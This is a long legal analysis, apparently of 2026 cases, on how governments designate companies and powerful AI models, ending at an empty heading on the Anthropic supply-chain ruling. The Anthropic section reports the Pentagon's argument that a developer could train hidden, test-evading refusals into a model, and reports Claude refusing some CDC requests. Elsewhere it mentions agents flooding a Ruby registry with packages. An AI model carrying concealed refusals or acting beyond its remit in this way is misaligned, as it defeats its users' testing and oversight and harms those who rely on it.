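The phone maker Xiaomi won the first big case in March 2021, under an older statute that required a listed company to be owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or government, or linked to the defence industry in a similar way. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award its founder had received as an outstanding "builder of socialism with Chinese characteristics". The judge noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004. The judge suspended the listing, and in May the Pentagon agreed to end it.

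Section 1260H is easier to satisfy. It covers any "military-civil fusion contributor", which includes a company that knowingly receives help from the Chinese government through technology programmes started by Chinese military planners. A district judge in Washington upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in July 2025 and that of DJI, the drone maker, in September 2025. Both companies appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington decided the cases four days apart in August 2026.

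In the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the main evidence was a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres enjoy tax breaks and subsidies. DJI argued that this proved only that it was eligible for the money. The judges needed only evidence that a reasonable person might accept, and they thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI had received the money. They gave little weight to a denial in a brief by DJI's lawyers.

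Both sides accepted that the listing also required DJI to "contribute" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The district judge had filled the gap with facts from elsewhere in the report and from the government's arguments in court. The appeals court said a judge may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and sent the case back. The district judge may now read the secret pages and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of them.

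DJI also complained of unequal treatment, because the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which it said had the same recognition and made products with military uses. The judges replied that an agency must explain itself when it departs from its own earlier decisions, but doesn't have to investigate every comparable company before it lists one. This standard is much less demanding than the one in the British *Bank Mellat* ruling. It is also awkward, because Larkfield could demand an explanation if an agency had examined its competitors and cleared them, but would have a weaker case if the agency had never looked at them.

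The Pentagon's evidence was worst in the case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026, and Judge James Boasberg suspended the listing on 7 August. According to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, the Pentagon had cited a "5.32% stake" held by a state-owned aircraft maker's fund. That figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi, and the fund owned about 0.001 per cent of the company. Other documents cited as evidence of WuXi's military ties named it only as an outside laboratory in other institutions' studies.

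The Pentagon therefore did best when it could connect a documented fact to a criterion in the statute. Congress has since made this easier with its 2024 amendments, which did not apply to the DJI decision. They let the Pentagon list a contributor because the Chinese government has named it a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers. The title is easy to prove but is weaker evidence of a military role than a contract with the army would be, so more precise criteria can make a list more predictable without making it more accurate.

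### The right to answer first

Due process, the US constitutional right to fair procedure, usually requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes something from them. Harm to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement. In the leading case, from 1971, a Wisconsin police chief had put up notices in every local liquor shop forbidding anyone to sell alcohol to a particular woman. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a hearing because she had lost both her good name and a legal right that everyone else had. A list barring cloud companies from serving Larkfield would be much the same, on a larger scale.

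The appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning to security lists in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated an Iranian opposition group as a terrorist organisation, treating it as the same body as the People's Mojahedin. The court held that before the decision became final, the department had to notify the groups, show them the unclassified evidence, and let them reply at least in writing. The department could withhold classified evidence, and could delay the notice only if it showed a particular need.

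*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied the same rules to a business. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon near airspace the Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure. Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The parties settled in 2015.

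The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024. That October, while Hesai was suing, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately replaced it with one based on additional evidence, which Hesai saw only afterwards. The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) ruled in Hesai's favor, holding that the Pentagon should have shown it the unclassified evidence before relisting it, because Hesai had suffered harm to its reputation and lost the right to compete for government contracts. The government said the mistake was harmless because Hesai had not identified anything it would have added, but the judges would not presume that a reply would have made no difference.

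DJI had lost on the same issue four days earlier, in an opinion by the same judge. Its lawyers argued only that the listing largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI had about 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market. They did not properly raise the loss of contracts, the argument on which Hesai won.

Even when Hesai won, the judges did what they had done with the Iranian groups and left the company's listing in place while the Pentagon went back and followed the right procedure. By then the Pentagon had also put Hesai on its 2026 list.

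### Secret evidence in Europe

European courts have gone further, in a case that began just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets within days, and nobody told him what the evidence was.

The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi in 2008. The UN Charter obliged EU countries to carry out the Security Council's decision, but the court held that an EU law still had to respect basic rights. The EU had to give Kadi reasons when it froze his money or soon afterwards, so that he could answer them and a court could check them. It did not have to warn him in advance, because a warning would have given him time to move the money. The judges kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European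 Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, received his comments, and kept him on the list.

Kadi sued again and won in 2013, when the Court of Justice ruled that the authority has to prove its reasons if the person disputes them. At least one sufficiently serious reason must be specific and well supported. Judges may look at secret material and decide for themselves whether it needs to stay secret. If the authority won't show them the material, they must decide the case without it. Most of the accusations against Kadi were specific enough, but the authorities had produced no evidence to answer his denials.

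The main difference from American law is how courts treat evidence that the government wants to keep secret. In the United States, the government can win with evidence that only the judge has seen. A European authority that won't show its evidence even to the judge cannot rely on it, so it has a good reason to declassify what it can. Commerce's single sentence about Zhipu would probably fail the 2013 test, because it mentions no project, date or customer that Zhipu could dispute.

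### When the legislature chooses the name

A legislature can avoid most of these procedures by naming the company in a statute. Congress did this to TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, in April 2024. The law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days. Like many proposed restrictions on AI developers, the law restricted the company's suppliers.

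Under the same law, the President can add another app if a company controlled by a foreign adversary runs it, it is large enough, and it poses a significant threat to national security. The President must first give public notice and send Congress a public report on the danger, steps that did not apply to TikTok because Congress had already decided to include it.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. TikTok argued that Congress had violated its freedom of speech and singled it out unfairly. The justices answered that TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the personal data it collected from 170 million Americans justified treating it differently. The government had submitted secret evidence, but the Court relied only on the public record, a choice Justice Gorsuch welcomed in a separate opinion.

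The main constitutional limit on naming people in statutes is the ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three named officials whom members of Congress considered subversive. But Congress may name someone if it has a good reason other than punishment. In 1977 the Court let Congress take control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers because Nixon was "a legitimate class of one".

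Punishment can be hard to tell from precaution. Judges ask whether the burden resembles traditional punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether members of Congress showed an intent to punish. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, argued that Congress had punished it by banning its software from federal computers, and lost in 2018. TikTok made the same argument and lost in the appeals court, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. The Supreme Court considered only TikTok's free speech claim.

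If Congress permanently banned Larkfield by name from buying chips, after members gave speeches about punishing it, Larkfield would have a reasonable argument against the ban. Its argument would be much weaker if the ban ended once it fixed a defined security problem. Larkfield would have a better chance against a similar law in Germany, which has a rule against single-case laws.

One advantage of naming companies in statutes is that elected politicians have to vote on the choice in public. But a company can't petition a legislature the way it petitions an agency, and another vote may be the only way off the list. Naming TikTok in a statute also didn't remove discretion, because the President postponed enforcement repeatedly and for longer than the law allowed.

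### How long removal takes

There is no reliable average. The January 2025 notice and the March notice on Chinese AI and computing companies together added 23 names and removed three. Individual cases vary from a few months to decades:

| Who | List | Time on it | What ended the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Pentagon's earlier list | 4 months (2021) | A court order |
| WuXi AppTec | Pentagon | 5 months (2026) | A court order |
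| Sandvine | Entity List | 8 months (2024) | Changes to its business |
| Yassin Kadi | United Nations | 11 years (2001–2012) | A review by a UN ombudsperson |
| People's Mojahedin | US terrorist organisations | 15 years (1997–2012) | A petition, after a court set a deadline for an answer |
| Three Indian nuclear bodies | Entity List | More than 25 years (to 2025) | Better relations with India |

These cases are mostly successes. Companies that never apply, or whose applications fail, are harder to count. Hesai had been listed for two and a half years when it won its appeal, and it is still waiting for the full benefit of that ruling.

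Sandvine was removed in the way the Entity List rules describe. Commerce had listed the Canadian company because Egypt's government used its network equipment to censor and monitor people. Sandvine withdrew from dozens of undemocratic countries, and the committee took it off the list. Commerce removed the three Indian nuclear bodies for a different reason. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, it explained that removing them would support energy cooperation and "the overall ambition and strategic direction of the U.S.-India partnership". It kept certain Indian nuclear facilities on the list. These removals were proper, since the list exists partly to serve foreign policy, but a company may do everything asked of it and still have to wait until its removal serves foreign policy.

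A court order doesn't necessarily keep a company off the list permanently. The Pentagon removed WuXi in November 2026 "without prejudice to relisting" (Zhang, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, 2026). Boasberg had expressly left the Pentagon free to relist WuXi if it accurately explained its evidence (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*, 2026).

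### Speed and secrecy

One good reason for governments to restrict a company before warning it is that the company may use the warning to evade the restrictions. In the Hesai case, the Pentagon said that companies might conceal their owners or move assets into new firms. The D.C. Circuit found this unconvincing for a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it. But the court accepted that surprise is sometimes necessary, citing a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. The same reasoning applies to chips, because a developer with a month's warning could buy enough to last for years, and nobody could easily get them back.

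The second reason is that evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and revealing it could endanger the source. Governments also argue that a listing is only a prediction of risk, so it shouldn't need the kind of proof that a criminal conviction does.

Critics answer that the prediction harms companies immediately. Boasberg began the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) with the sentence "A scarlet letter sends a clear message: keep away." WuXi earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from American customers, and some of them cancelled contracts within weeks. After its own listing, Alibaba dropped dozens of lobbyists who could have argued against it in Washington, because their other clients feared losing Pentagon contracts if they shared a lobbyist with Alibaba. A judge ruled in October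 that the government couldn't withhold contracts for that reason, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026).

*US judge's halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec* (Tao, 2026) quotes Gao Lingyun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who calls the American approach "list-first, evidence-later". The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an obvious interest in the subject, but the WuXi case supports the criticism. The company could have corrected the mistake about the 5.32 per cent in one letter, and the fund's holdings were not secret intelligence.

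The case for listing a company without warning is therefore much stronger when the list stops chip shipments than when it mainly bars companies from contracts. The Pentagon's timing also makes it harder to claim urgency. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military* reported that the Pentagon published its 2026 list in February and withdrew it at once, before a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping. The Pentagon said it was reviewing the list for updates. Two memory-chip makers dropped from the February version were back on the list in June. If the Pentagon could wait four months for its own review, it could probably have given WuXi a few weeks to check the figures.

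## How do regulators designate large firms and powerful AI models?

Financial and technology regulators tend to designate a company because it is very large or its product is very powerful, so its failure or misuse would hurt many people outside it. Unlike companies on a security list, which officials pick out of suspicion, these companies need not have done anything wrong. Designation normally just adds duties, such as holding more capital or testing a model.

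### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the council put a company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree. Members must consider ten factors, such as how much the company has borrowed, its links with other big financial firms, and how closely other regulators already watch it.

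FSOC's 2012 guidance set out a three-stage review. Staff first filtered companies by size and a few other numerical measures, then studied the rest without telling them. Companies learned of the review and could respond only in the third stage. MetLife, a large insurer, reached that stage in July 2013. It met FSOC staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages before the members voted 9–1 in December 2014 to designate it. FSOC had also designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, but only MetLife sued, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm.

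A federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She found three faults.

1. FSOC ignored how vulnerable MetLife was. Its guidance had divided its criteria into two groups, one for how much damage a company's distress would do and one for how likely the company was to get into distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC used both groups to measure damage and refused to estimate the likelihood. An agency has to explain such a change, but FSOC insisted that there was none.
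2. FSOC never estimated the losses. Under its guidance, a threat had to be severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. FSOC added up what other firms had at stake, noting for example that holders of $30.6 billion in one kind of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses", but did not work out how much they would lose. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral. It argued that lenders who sold the collateral would push down prices and spread the trouble elsewhere, which is reasonable, but it didn't estimate that effect either.
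3. FSOC refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. MetLife put the cost in the billions and argued that such a burden could make it weaker. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules for designated insurers, so nobody could calculate the cost precisely. Collyer didn't accept this as an excuse, because FSOC had called the cost irrelevant and had not promised to consider it later.

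The first two faults are hard to defend, since FSOC failed to follow its own test. The ruling on cost is more doubtful. The relevant section of Dodd-Frank doesn't mention cost, and Collyer based the duty to consider it on a phrase that lets FSOC consider other "risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate. Before the ruling, *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015) argued that Congress allowed only a very deferential review and that the designation easily passed it. Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with Collyer and that the government planned to appeal. The next administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court has decided the point.

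FSOC also had a serious argument for ignoring how likely a company is to fail. Designation is meant to prepare for failures that nobody expects, much as a building inspector checks how far a fire would spread without estimating the chance of one. But if likelihood never counts, nearly every huge company qualifies. Legislators writing an AI law must likewise choose whether to consider only what a criminal could do with Larkfield's model, or also how likely a criminal is to get it.

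### Guidance that changes with the president

FSOC has reversed its position on these questions twice without any change in the statute, and has proposed to reverse it again. In 2019, under President Trump, it promised to weigh costs and benefits before any designation and to assess how likely a company was to get into trouble. It also planned "off ramps" that would let companies fix a problem and avoid designation, according to RegReport's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). In 2023, under President Biden, it replaced that guidance. In March 2026 it proposed to rescind the 2023 version and largely restore the 2019 one, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026).

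Under the new proposal, FSOC would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market and would designate a company only if that failed or could not work, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). A company under review would generally get 180 days to reduce the risk, as FindKnowDo's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations* reports. Jonathan Gould, one of the regulators on the council, had worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

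In July the council was still working on the final text, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The summary of its September meeting in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. The inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a council member, had audited the designation process. FDIC OIG (2026) did not judge whether the process was adequate, because it expected the new proposal to change the process materially.

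American Banker notes that FSOC has not designated any company for more than a decade, and that the last designated companies lost that status during Trump's first term. Published guidance helped MetLife because a judge could hold FSOC to it. But it gives much weaker protection to a company planning ten years ahead, since each new administration can rewrite it. If Congress wants an agency to consider likelihood and cost when designating AI developers, it should put those criteria in the statute.

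### Numbers that shift the burden of proof

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 uses numbers more directly to identify "gatekeepers", companies whose online services other businesses need to reach their customers. The law gives gatekeepers additional duties. For instance, they must let users remove preinstalled apps, and may not rank their own products above competitors' products. The law defines gatekeepers by descriptive criteria, and presumes that a company meets each criterion if it passes a numerical threshold.

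| What makes a company a gatekeeper | When the law presumes it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in three or more member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
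| An entrenched and durable position, now or soon | The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that passes the thresholds must notify the European Commission and can attach arguments that, "exceptionally", it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission may reject these arguments at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, or it may open a market investigation.

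ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tested how strong these arguments must be. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU when ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* notes that ByteDance was the only gatekeeper with EU turnover below €7.5 billion, so it qualified on market value. ByteDance objected that most of this value came from China. The Commission answered that the threshold measures a company's financial strength, including its ability to buy rivals, wherever the money comes from.

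In the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) ruled against ByteDance, which had argued that raising doubts should be enough to force an investigation. The judges held that the company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, although it need not disprove them conclusively. Evidence doesn't have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to the thresholds. Low EU turnover could not help by itself, because the law lets a company qualify on either turnover or market value.

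ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. Courthouse News reported that, at the hearing, ByteDance's lawyers said the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched giants, and the Commission replied that the law exists to act before a platform becomes untouchable. On 15 October 2026 the court's adviser, Andrea Biondi, recommended dismissing the appeal. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported that judges follow such opinions about four times in five and that a judgment was expected in the coming months.

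Biondi would keep the high standard but require the Commission to investigate once a company's arguments were "genuinely compelling", whereas under the text of the law it only "may" do so (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). Schrepel, a competition scholar, criticizes the whole approach. In ordinary competition cases, the authority bears the burden of proof and the company can bring new evidence to court, but on Biondi's reading a gatekeeper must submit everything with its first notification.

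In return, the Commission can act quickly. It designated ByteDance nine weeks after the notification, while MetLife's case took 17 months from the first notice to the vote. ByteDance took one week to answer the Commission's preliminary view.

Firms have used the right to rebut to keep some services from being designated, including Samsung's browser, Microsoft's Bing and Edge, and Apple's iMessage (Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*). Courts can also correct the Commission, though slowly. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Meta's Marketplace, which the Commission had made in September 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission had not properly identified Marketplace's business users after Meta changed the service (European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation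 as a gatekeeper under the DMA*). The ruling had little effect because the Commission had removed the designation a year earlier, when Marketplace fell below the user threshold (Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger*).

The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the numerical thresholds. In June 2026 it preliminarily found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are gatekeepers, although neither meets them, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). On 4 December, TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reported that a final decision was still weeks away.

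### How the EU AI Act classifies a model

The EU AI Act of 2024 borrows much of this procedure but applies it to models instead of companies. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change this threshold as training methods and hardware improve, and can add other indicators.

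Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer failed to report.

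The AI Act's wording is so close to the DMA's that the ByteDance case will probably influence how courts read it. The Act may even be harder on the company. A platform has a chance of an investigation if it seriously calls the presumption into question, but an AI developer has to demonstrate that its model doesn't present systemic risks. The developer may also have to do this before the model is finished. At the speeds used earlier, a training run on 40,000 H100 chips passes 10²⁵ operations in about ten days. If Larkfield plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶, it knows from the start that it will cross the threshold, so its arguments are due some nine months before it has a finished model to test.

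A second route partly makes up for the weaknesses of compute as a measure. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what it must look at:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
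- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

These criteria let the Commission designate a small but very capable model. But the Annex doesn't rank them or set a minimum for most of them. A popular model of ordinary ability could score highly on the last two, and a developer would struggle to predict how the Commission will weigh the criteria. The requirement that a model be equivalent to the most advanced models gives a court a clearer standard than the list does.

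Six months after such a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess it by giving objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess. Read literally, Article 52 gives this right only to developers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The compute presumption covers Larkfield's model automatically, so Larkfield would have no equivalent right if the model fell far behind the frontier two years later.

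Once a model is classified, its developer must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act applies to models on the EU market, but that it is unclear whether it applies to models a developer uses only internally. Bexley, whose own staff are its only users, might therefore escape these duties. OpenAI did report its breach of Hugging Face to the Commission's AI Office, although an unreleased model was mainly responsible. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages. LawAI thinks one reason may be that the Act defines a "serious incident" with finished AI systems in mind, not models.

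### The power to withdraw a model

Article 93 gives the Commission the much stronger power to ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's original timetable, this power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments mainly to postpone separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

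Article 93 is more specific about some of the three kinds of request than others. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a withdrawal or recall, the harshest measure, the article mentions no such evaluation and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably interpret those words more strictly, because EU law requires proportionality anyway, but the legislature could easily have removed the doubt. It would be odd if the Commission needed stronger evidence to ask for a better filter than to take the model off the market.

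Other provisions give the developer some protection. The Commission must state its grounds and must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. It may also start a "structured dialogue", in which the developer offers commitments that the Commission can then make binding. This closely resembles the off-ramp in FSOC's proposal.

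The Act calls all these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, which had $4 billion of revenue last year, the maximum would be $120 million. A company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling.

Article 93 concerns the model's availability on the EU market, so the Commission could not use it to take away Larkfield's chips or investors, or to stop a training run in Texas. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, and a recall can do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

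### Would this design work for cutting off a developer?

All three systems follow much the same sequence. A company comes under consideration because of its size or ability, it can argue against designation, the regulator gives reasons for its decision, and the decision is reviewed later. FSOC must review each designation every year, and the Commission must review each gatekeeper at least every three years. GE Capital lost its designation in 2016 after selling most of its business, a clearer route to removal than the Entity List offers.

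The two older laws also contain harsher powers, but size alone does not trigger them.

| Law | What designation brings | Harsher measures | What they require in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | Federal Reserve supervision and stricter financial rules | Limits on mergers and products, or forced sales | A "grave threat" to financial stability, a chance of a hearing, and the agreement of two-thirds of FSOC |
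| Digital Markets Act | Duties towards users and competitors | A break-up or a ban on takeovers | At least three findings of a breach within eight years, and a new investigation |
| EU AI Act | Testing, security and incident reports | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | "Necessary and appropriate" |

This separation makes sense because a numerical presumption produces mistakes, which do less harm when they only add duties. The presumption saves time and puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the evidence, but companies wait a long time for relief. MetLife remained designated for 15 months before Judge Collyer removed the designation, and Marketplace's case took 33 months. ByteDance asked the court to suspend its duties during the case, and the court refused.

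Compute, like spending, helps a regulator decide which developers to watch but doesn't show whose model is dangerous. If the law presumed from the amount of compute that a model was dangerous, Larkfield could hardly rebut that presumption, because it would have to prove that nobody will ever find a way to misuse its model.

Supporters of tougher rules can answer that other industries already carry this burden. A drug company may not sell a medicine until it has shown that it is safe enough, and few people consider that arbitrary. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, releasing it by mistake would also be much worse than delaying it by mistake. This is a strong argument for making developers pass tests before they release a model, but it depends on having a test that a company can pass, and AI evaluations still lack the settled methods of drug trials. The argument is also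 stronger for holding back a new product than for restricting a company's entire supply of chips, because its existing customers depend on those chips.

A legislature could therefore use the presumption to collect evidence but still require the government to prove that a cut-off is justified. Before taking away Larkfield's computing power, an official would have to answer the questions that FSOC avoided in MetLife's case: how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and what the restriction would cost the developer and its customers. The official could answer with ranges, because requiring exact probabilities would block action against any new danger.

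Periodic review would need to change too. A company that has to file reports can wait six months for a review, but a company without chips needs one within weeks. The review also can't depend on size, because a developer that loses its computing power soon stops being large. A size test would then lift the restriction whether or not anyone had fixed the model.

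## Why did US courts disagree over the Anthropic supply-chain designation?

In March 2026, the Pentagon (officially the Department of War) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A California judge set aside one designation in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The courts disagreed largely because the two laws define a supply-chain risk in different words. But the judges also drew opposite conclusions about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements.

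### The contract dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon's version allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

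That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said the military wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. So the argument was more about whether a supplier could set limits stricter than the law than about any planned use.

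On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

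The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on new contract terms. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. (The California court dates this order to 5 March, but the appeals court dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

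### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which protects the military's national security systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), whose exclusion power is in 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Both laws required him to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that Anthropic had to sue in two places because FASCSA sends challenges straight to the appeals court in Washington.

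| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product or system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
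| Where a supplier can sue | District court | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September |

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that a global supply chain left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Neither the statute's definition nor the Pentagon's mentions a supplier that openly refuses to allow certain uses of its product.

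### The government's case

The government argued that the military cannot depend on a model if the company that trains it wants a say in how the military uses it. Because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, the company could train a hidden refusal into the next version if it disapproved of an operation, and testing might miss it.

Michael pointed to three events. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. At a meeting that December, he said, Anthropic's leaders told Pentagon officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also, in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)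 says press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

The government also said that its ordinary contracting powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, because Claude could still reach the military inside other companies' products. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, made a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

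The appeals court also considered the ongoing war when it refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case was pending. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

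These are good reasons to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It is less clear that these reasons make Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### The California ruling

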